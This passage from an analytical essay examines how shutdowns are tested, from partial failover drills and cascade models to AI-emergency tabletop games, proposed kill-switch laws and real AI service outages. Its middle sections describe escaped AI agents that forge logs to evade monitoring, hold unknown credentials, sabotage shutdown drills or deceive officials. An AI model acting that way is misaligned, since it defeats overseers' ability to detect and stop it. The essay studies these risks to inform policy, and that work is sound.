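If each region has 25 percent spare capacity, at most one fifth of them (0.25/1.25) can shut down before the rest are overloaded. Suppose ten regions each carry 100 units and can carry 125. If one shuts down, the other nine carry about 111 units each and users notice nothing. If two shut down, the other eight carry exactly 125 each. If three shut down, the remaining seven would need to carry about 143 each, which exceeds their capacity. A test that shuts down one region passes every time and doesn't reveal the overload that occurs when three shut down.

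The measurements taken during the test are more useful than the pass. Staff who see the load rise from 100 to 111 units and know the true limit is 125 can calculate that shutting down a third region would exceed it. Meta extrapolates from smaller tests in a similar way. The weak point is the limit, which often comes from a specification that nobody has checked under load.

Real users also behave less neatly than users in the model. If those who lose their region try twice as often, each closed region sends 200 units to the others instead of 100, and the limit falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Even without the extra attempts, if they all go to the two neighbouring regions, each neighbour carries 150 units and overloads after a single closure. A small test would expose this problem if the organisers looked at the load on the neighbours and not at the national average.

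A restart can also fail only when too many regions start at once. Suppose the ten regions share a supply of 1,250 units of electricity, and each uses 100 units normally and 200 while starting. Two regions can start while the other eight run normally, since that takes 1,200 units, but starting three at once would take 1,300. Testing one region at a time would not reveal this limit.

When all N regions shut down, no region is left to take the load, so the model no longer applies. The work then has to go to a different kind of fallback, such as paper or extra staff. An exercise that only moves users to another region does not test that fallback.

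### How much repeated passes can prove

Organisers may still treat a long run of successful tests as proof that a system is safe. Suppose each test has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

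For more than a few tests, this bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 clean tests, the rule gives 15 percent, and the exact bound is about 14 percent. A system that fails about one time in seven would still pass all 20 tests roughly 5 percent of the time.

After three tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is still 63 percent. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 tests without a failure. Facebook could run that many drain tests in a few years, but a government that held a national exercise every three years would need almost 900 years.

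The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and they rarely are. Twenty tests of the same region on quiet Saturday mornings, with the same staff on duty, provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests. Earlier passes become weaker evidence when the system changes, as Netflix's does constantly.

The more serious limit is that the bound covers only failures that a test of that size and kind could trigger. A station that had passed a weekly EAS test for ten years would have about 520 clean results, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at roughly 0.6 percent. Yet of the stations and cable systems that reported, nearly a fifth missed the first national alert. In the ten-region example, 100 clean tests of one region put the failure rate for losing one region below about 3 percent, even though the system always fails when it loses three.

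### Making a partial test more informative

Organisers can block outside help, as FEMA did in 2019 by leaving out the internet feed and as Google does by forbidding its key experts to assist during a disaster test. If a city gave up AI models for a week but its companies sent their work to offices elsewhere that still used them, the city would learn very little about working without AI. A useful test would require the companies to keep their work in the city.

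Blocking outside help is sometimes too dangerous, since no hospital should turn away a patient to make an exercise more realistic. The organisers can instead record every transferred patient, borrowed worker and telephone call for advice, then assess whether each helper would have been available if the whole country had lost the technology. The result is less certain than with a real block, but this method costs almost nothing and harms nobody.

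An exercise could also withdraw one function everywhere. If all the hospitals in a country stopped using AI to write up doctors' notes on the same day, no hospital could pass the typing to another, and the agencies that supply temporary clerks would receive all the requests at once. This is still a partial-live exercise, because every other use of AI would continue, but it could reach a national threshold that a complete shutdown in one city would not. It would miss conflicts between functions, because the courts, which might need the same clerks in a full shutdown, would not be asking for any.

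Experimental economists use randomised saturation designs to measure how a treatment's effects change with the share of people treated. Researchers divide people into groups, such as towns, and randomly vary the share treated from group to group. They then choose at random who gets the treatment within each group. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) places the method between two simpler designs, one that treats the same share of every group and one that treats each group entirely or not at all. It recommends *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2018), by Baird, Bohren and colleagues, as a reference.

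Researchers use such designs when a treatment may affect people who did not receive it. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites, among others, an experiment on business training in Kenyan markets, where a trained shopkeeper might take customers from an untrained one, and an experiment on observers at voter registration centres in Ghana, who might drive irregularities to centres without observers.

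Suppose a shutdown exercise covers 40 towns. The organisers randomly assign ten towns to each of four levels, at which 0, 10, 30 or 60 percent of companies lose the technology, and choose those companies at random. They then compare the companies that kept it across the four levels. If the backlog at these companies is about the same at 0 and 10 percent but far longer at 30, displaced work is overloading them, and the threshold lies between 10 and 30 percent. A test at a single level would give only one average and would not show where the overload begins.

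*Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) notes that the designs earlier researchers found optimal tend to concentrate on a few extreme points. Extreme levels are efficient for measuring a linear effect, but locating a threshold requires several levels in between. Each extra level leaves fewer towns at every level, so the results become noisier unless more towns take part.

A more basic problem is that towns affect one another. Saturation designs do not estimate effects accurately when the groups affect each other, according to *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023). Companies that lose a technology may send work to another town, or wait for the same national helpline as everybody else. Even with a 60 percent shutdown in ten of the towns, the technology would still be running in most of the country, as would any national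 supplier that both it and its fallback depend on. The method is good for finding local thresholds, such as the point at which a town runs short of clerks, but much weaker for finding national ones.

### Whether models can fill the gap

When a threshold depends on known quantities, as the limit on rotating outages in Texas does, a full-scale test is often unnecessary because engineers can put the results of small tests into a computer model and calculate the rest.

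Research on cascading failure shows that such models can be very useful but can also mislead badly. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that depend on each other, as when a power station needs a computer server to control it and the server needs electricity from the station. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later overview, describes how the failure of one station in such a pair of networks can black out more than half of the system.

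The cascade starts when some nodes in the first network fail, which makes their partners in the second fail as well. The second network breaks into pieces, and nodes cut off from its main cluster stop working. Their partners in the first network then fail, which breaks up that network further. This continues until the failures stop or no working nodes are left.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that a single network with random links holds together if its nodes have more than one link each on average. Two interdependent networks need an average of more than 2.445. The table applies their model to very large networks with an average of four links per node. It shows the share of nodes still working after a random share fails, both in a single network and in one of two interdependent networks.

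| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

After a 10 percent test, the two columns differ by three percentage points, which an engineer could easily attribute to chance. At 40 percent, the single network still has more than half its nodes, but the linked networks have collapsed completely. The collapse happens at just under 39 percent, so even a 35 percent test would leave a good part of both networks running.

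An engineer who knew about the link could have predicted this without switching anything off, but one who didn't would have used the single-network model and trusted a wrong answer. Leaving out the link can even reverse the conclusion about which network design is safer. In a single network, more variation in how many connections each node has makes random failures less damaging, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that it makes interdependent networks more vulnerable. The objection therefore fails for the dependencies that matter most in a shutdown, because engineers can't model a connection they don't know exists. Meta's and Google's engineers found several such connections only by switching things off.

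Real systems also differ from these random networks. Engineers choose where to put power lines, operators intervene, and not every node depends on a partner. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) lists some models in which the change is continuous instead of sudden. It also lists a study of power grids by Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), whose title states that small vulnerable sets determine large cascades. If that holds for other systems, the choice of which 10 percent to switch off may matter more than whether to switch off 10 or 20 percent, and a test of a randomly chosen region could easily miss the vulnerable set.

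Models and partial tests are more useful together. The organisers can use a 10 percent test to measure loads and find missing connections, add both to a model, and record its prediction for 20 percent before testing that. If they use the single-network model by mistake, their predictions will be too high by about three points at 10 percent, five at 20 and nine at 30. They could see from the growing error, while more than half the nodes were still working, that they had left something out. They could not check the collapse at 40 percent without causing it, but they would have good reason to stop at 30 and look for the missing connection.

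## Tabletop exercises and shutdown powers for an AI emergency

Partial tests and models both depend on someone being willing to switch off part of a system, but the publicly known exercises for an AI emergency are discussions. The fullest account comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI has confirmed that its staff also hold discussions. American lawmakers have proposed giving officials the power to order an AI shutdown, but the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives, would not require anyone to practise one.

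### RAND's Robot Insurgency game

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a tabletop exercise that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security crises, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

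| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Seventeen of the 50 players had worked in government, and only in the fourth run had every player done so. The other players were analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks. Nobody seems to have represented the AI companies, data centres or utilities that would have to carry out a shutdown.

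In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible.

Players found this very difficult, because each suspect called for a different response. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, the United States and China would have to work together to lock down their networks quickly. The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame,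 such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they were trying to achieve. All four groups wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted a private channel to China and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

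In every run, the players wanted to switch off infected or vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk or what harm disconnecting them would cause. With nothing more detailed to use, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also realised that the government would need the cooperation of the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines, since a compromised robot might not respond to a command sent over the network.

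The discussions revealed some less obvious problems. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks the government would use to coordinate its response. They found this shared dependency without switching anything off. In every run, at least some players thought that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require AI. A complete AI halt would remove that defence, so planners have to decide whether to exempt defensive systems. Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group reached a consensus.

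The game rehearsed only part of an AI halt, because the players spent much of their time on the robots, vehicles and pumps that an AI system might control rather than on the models themselves. RAND also supplied the options they discussed and made small changes to the scenario between runs, so some of the agreement among the four groups may reflect the game's design. Still, the group made up entirely of current and former officials shared the analyst groups' doubts that the government could carry out a wide shutdown.

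The players said they needed a detailed response plan before a crisis, and that the country had not done the thinking needed to write one. American exercise doctrine recommends assigning such work and setting a deadline for it. RAND can publish the finding, but it cannot assign the work to a government department or set the deadline. Smith and colleagues planned to run the game again and give players draft plans to criticise.

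### Exercises at the AI companies

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios report of 9 October, Curi (2026) writes that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which fairly describes a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment, so the format of its planning is less certain.

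The planning Axios reported concerned a public and political revolt against AI. The planners assumed that Democrats in Congress would quickly try to shut AI down but run into difficulties. Legislators might not understand the technology, the economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure, and anyone could download open-weight models and run them without the developer's involvement. Most of the work went into educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

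Such planning might help a company decide who speaks to the government in the first few hours, but it would teach its engineers nothing about stopping a model. OpenAI's "range" of scenarios may well include operational ones, which a company would have good reasons to keep private. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they are right, practising how to stop a model is at least as urgent as preparing for the politics.

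### What an order to stop would involve

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six steps that people could take if the American government wanted to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The last step is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
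| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials (passwords and access keys) | The developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
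| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, and companies that rent out data centre space | Officials have to reach many private companies, one missed connection is enough to cause a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

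The first two steps may already be unreliable. Colgan and colleagues see signs that AI agents in tests can evade monitoring, and agents have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

They illustrate the later steps with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers in somebody else's data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It has also created new credentials for itself, and nobody has a complete list of them. The original developer can't stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on. Somebody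 then has to get a court order or persuade the data centre's operator to act.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut grid power to a data centre both quickly and legally. They call this option a weak backstop at best and think the realistic route is through the courts if companies will not act voluntarily. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train it.

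A capable system could make several of the six steps fail at once by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by tampering with the computers that would carry it out. The risk from such a system therefore can't be calculated by treating the failures as independent, which would give a one-in-a-million chance of all six failing if each failed one time in ten. Colgan and colleagues also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify.

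The steps are not always in order of how disruptive they are. *AI Kill Switches*, which Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead sorts shutdown methods by the level at which someone intervenes, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has narrow and broad options. A network operator could block a single address or cut the connections between many. A data centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Each level also has an "intervention owner" with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

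Officials would therefore need to know a good deal before they gave an order. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions they might have to answer:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that would stop it?
- Who controls the means of doing that, and how can officials contact them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

Stopping a criminal who is misusing a commercial model might require only blocking an address or account, while stopping an agent that escaped without its operator's knowledge could require several broader actions by different owners. A rehearsal of only one kind of incident would therefore test only some of the switches and some of the people.

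### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the technology down. It would cover companies that provide AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, if the computing power used to develop the systems would cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write the rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them every year.

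The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

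The bill requires the department to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review, but only after a company confirms that it has carried out a real order. It does not require a drill or any periodic test of the switch, so the government might first learn that a switch does not work during an emergency. The department could perhaps choose to add tests to its annual rules, or recommend them in the voluntary standards that it would have to publish within 180 days.

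When writing the rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. But no hospital or utility would have to test its fallback.

The definition of an incident also excludes events during "structured testing". If a model sabotaged its own shutdown in a drill, the company would apparently not have to report it as an incident. The exclusion is partly sensible, since companies would avoid drills if every failure could bring an emergency order. However, the government might never hear about such sabotage, which is the most important thing a drill could find. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to report drill results separately.

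An order under the bill would go to the AI company, not to an internet carrier, a utility or an independent data centre. It would therefore mostly support the first three steps on the Brown list, and the fourth if the company ran its own data centre. In the Brown example, the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer might be covered but could not stop the adapted agent. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The bill also never mentions stopping a training run, so it might not provide for every kind of AI halt.

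### The civil-liberties objection

In two runs of RAND's exercise, players raised concerns about civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches into large numbers of networked products. The U.S. House of Representatives bill raises a more specific concern, that the government could order a company to cut off a particular person in an emergency. The accounts a company must be able to suspend include those that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or just the company's terms of service.

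The bill would give that person no appeal. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Supporters can reply that a hearing before every shutdown would make the power useless, and that the bill requires the secretary to act proportionately and report each order to Congress. This is a reasonable defence of acting first and reviewing later, but a less convincing defence of the threshold, because a covered incident need not involve any harm. An incident would qualify if a model concealed an action from a monitoring system or pursued a goal its developer or operator had not intended. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that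 it remains dangerously unclear who would use shutdown switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

### California and the other bills

California may come closer to requiring a test. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state published its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and its Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

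Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. This is more than the federal bill requires, but the value of a demonstration would depend on details that legislators haven't settled. Withdrawing a model from paying customers for ten minutes would be a partial-live exercise, but a company could instead stop one idle copy on a test server, which would not be one. A single demonstration would also go out of date as the company replaced its models and moved them to other computers.

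An independent party would have to judge the result. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them. Even an independently judged demonstration by a developer would not show whether the developer's customers could manage without the model.

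The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to create "real shutdown authority".

Feldgoise and colleagues count a U.S. Senate bill, S. 5417, and another House bill, from Representative Thomas Kean, among the recent proposals to require kill switches. All of these were still proposals when they wrote in November 2026. Curi found some support in both parties and in the industry for requiring a kill switch, but reported that company executives saw no chance of AI regulation passing at that point.

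### What discussions can settle

Whatever happens to the bills, officials could use a tabletop exercise to work out who would order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act involves three senior officials, and an exercise could start with one of them unreachable. It could also have California order a company to shut down a model that federal agencies are using to defend their networks. A discussion would expose that conflict within minutes, and lawyers could work on it before an emergency. But agreement reached in a discussion may not last, as the dispute over who was in charge during Crimson Contagion showed.

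Organisers can also find out whether they know whom to call. They would need to invite the data centre operators and internet carriers, who seem to have been missing from RAND's game, and have people actually dial the numbers, preferably at night. Google learned from its emergency conference call that a written plan is not enough.

A tabletop discussion can also test the threshold for a shutdown. The Texas grid operator had set its triggers for power cuts in advance, but an AI incident has no single measurement like the grid's reserves. Organisers could instead give officials from each department the same ten invented incidents and ask them separately which ones justify a shutdown. If the officials disagree about half of the incidents, the legal definition is too vague to apply quickly.

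A discussion cannot show whether a shutdown would work. The participants may all agree that the cloud provider will cancel an agent's credentials, but the agent could have others that none of them know about. Engineers can look for these in their records, but to find out whether they have missed any, they have to cancel the known credentials and see whether the agent, or a harmless stand-in, can still get in. A data centre manager can describe the backup generators from memory, but might not know which machines would keep running if somebody tried to turn everything off.

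Whether essential services would cope is even harder to learn from a discussion. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can protect against the risks. A water company's manager might tell the other participants in an exercise that the company could manage without AI, unaware that the contractor who schedules its repairs relies on a model. The manager would soon discover this dependence if the model stopped, as some organisations discovered theirs when an AI service failed without warning.

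## Real interruptions of AI services as unplanned partial tests

AI services have already stopped for some users, some functions and, once, a whole country. Hardly any of these interruptions were planned exercises, but they took away a technology that people were using. How much people learned depended mostly on whether someone happened to be taking measurements at the time.

### Chatbots during the Chinese university entrance exam

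In June 2025, China's most popular chatbots stopped recognising pictures during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, as Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. The aim was to stop candidates from photographing a question and asking for the answer. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao among the chatbots affected during exam hours from 7 to 10 June.

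In May 2026, the companies told Chinese state television that they would repeat the restriction that year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). They would block photo-based question solving during exam hours, again from 7 to 10 June, but still answer everyday questions. Online homework tools for schoolchildren would also restrict their answers.

The 2025 suspension is the closest real case to withdrawing one function everywhere at once. A student who lost the function on Qwen could not use Doubao instead, because competing companies had turned it off for the same hours. It is therefore good evidence that rivals can coordinate a stop when they know the date long in advance and the function is narrow.

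The restriction is much weaker evidence about dependence on AI. The exam halls already banned phones and used signal jammers, so the students the companies wanted to stop could hardly have used the chatbots anyway. Mothership reported that the restriction did affect some university students, presumably because the companies could not identify who was sitting an exam. Nobody seems to have counted the refused requests or asked what those university students did instead.

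A more lasting withdrawal followed in July 2026, when Doubao and Qwen moved to shut down features for building custom AI tutors, companions and other characters before new government rules took effect on 15 July. Doubao planned to make the related data unrecoverable after 15 October, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights during a shutdown, but users may also need their own settings and records for a restart.

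### Italy without ChatGPT, April 2023

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI had responded to them. It applied throughout Italy, but only to ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working.

The best-known result is that Italian programmers' output fell by half just after Italy blocked ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared output on the Monday and Tuesday before the block with output on the Monday and Tuesday after it, and subtracted the change over the same days in Austria and France.

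The halving applies to only one measure, the chance that a user published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to download). On an average day, 2.4 percent of users who listed an employer or other organisation did so. The block cut this by 1.2 percentage points, but the effect had disappeared by the Wednesday. Three broader measures of the same users' activity did not change significantly, and no measure changed significantly among users who listed no organisation.

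Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had lost the two days because they were looking for a way around the block. Virtual private networks can make a user appear to be in another country. Italian searches about them rose by 52 points on Google's scale of relative search interest on the first working day, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, the unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent.

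Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on output. Users became nearly a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day, though this result weakened once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Programmers with newer accounts produced slightly more than before, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners wrong answers or distracting them.

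*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole four weeks and reached a different conclusion. It compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages. The least experienced lost the most productivity, whereas in the four-day study they had gained.

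The longer study is the better guide to the effects of a halt, because software takes weeks to write and test, and a study of a few days before Easter could easily miss a slowdown. But a longer window gives unrelated differences between countries more time to affect the result. A loss of several percent over a month is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and the 50 percent figure should not be used as an estimate of lost productivity.

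Investors expected something worse, and during the block shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed companies by about 9 percent (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). That gap reflects what investors feared while nobody knew how long the block would last, so it doesn't measure the work lost in April.

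### Outages in 2025 and 2026

AI services also fail by accident, and their operators' incident reports describe some of the failures that a deliberate stop could cause. On 20 April 2026 a temporary fault overloaded the system that checks whether each ChatGPT request is authorised. OpenAI (2026) found that the system had too little spare capacity and that automatic retries made the overload worse. Some users were told to log in again but couldn't.

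The outage of 23 July began during routine network maintenance at a company that provides OpenAI's infrastructure. The company's software extended the work to the wrong devices and cut off traffic to a whole region. OpenAI began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour later (OpenAI, 2026). After the connection was restored, the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic started dropping OpenAI's traffic in other regions, and the service failed again. OpenAI promised to expand its tests for the loss of a region, a drill that Facebook had run for years. Two days later, OpenAI had two more interruptions, caused by an incompatible configuration update (OpenAI, 2026).

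ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Such outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for the three to fail together. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure affected other companies too. Nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

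Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time to the end of Claude's at 9:16. But OpenAI fixed its first fault at about 8:17 and then had a second spell of errors, so the true overlap may have been shorter.

The table also uses OpenAI's incident log (2025) and two copies of Claude's status records: IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

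| Date | Service | Recorded length | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and other OpenAI services | 15 h 24 min | OpenAI |
| 3 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 h 30 min, on and off | IsDown |
| 20 April 2026 | ChatGPT | 1 h 42 min | OpenAI |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and other OpenAI services | 6 h 42 min | OpenAI |
| 25 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex and other OpenAI services | 51 min, then 34 min | OpenAI |
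| 3 September 2026 | Claude | 2 h 57 min | Pulsetic |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | 3 h 37 min | Ticong |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | 34 min, then a second spell | Xinhua |

These durations are a poor measure of severity. The 15 hours in June 2025 run from OpenAI's first notice to the recovery of the last component, and the service worked for many people during much of that time. The companies usually report "elevated errors" for "some users" without saying how many. An hour in which every request fails could do more harm than a day in which one request in 20 fails.

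### Effects on work and switching to rivals

The clearest measurement of an outage's effects comes from the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages during American trading hours. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* lists eight major ones between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level. The drop was larger for companies that had released news that day, and larger among professional investors than private ones.

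Trading did not decline markedly until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest news rather than to place orders. The delay matters for short exercises, because if an organisation switched off its AI for 20 minutes and nothing happened, people might just have been finishing work that the AI had already helped with.

The figures are also more than three years old, and dependence may have grown since then. After the September 2026 outages, IT Pro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* carried a comment warning that even short interruptions can have cascading effects on teams and customers. This is plausible, but it is an opinion, with no count of delayed orders or unanswered customers to support it.

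There is even less evidence of people moving to rival models. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* reports that Gemini and Claude had minor spikes in traffic during one ChatGPT outage but mostly remained stable. A minor spike could mean that few people switched, or that many did and the rivals had ample spare capacity. Only the providers' own figures could show which.

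Switching is also harder for a company than for someone with two chatbots open in a browser. Many companies connect their software to a model through an API, an interface for programs, and Ticong points out that this software can switch providers automatically only if engineers have set that up beforehand. Even a prepared customer might have been stuck on 3 September. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that programmers using coding agents, which write and run code for them, lost all three obvious options at once. Some users of OpenAI's Codex had to reconnect their mobile devices after the service came back.

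### Delaying a training run

A halt to training would burden different people. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, before developers refine its behaviour. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

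No hospital or bank needed a fallback, because the delay did not take away any model that customers were already using. The delay mainly affects Anthropic, which will have its next model later and may fall behind competitors. Losing the existing models for six weeks would have disrupted customers from the first hour. Planners preparing for "stopping AI" should therefore treat delaying a new model and withdrawing existing ones as separate events with different consequences.

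The cheaper stop may also achieve less. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

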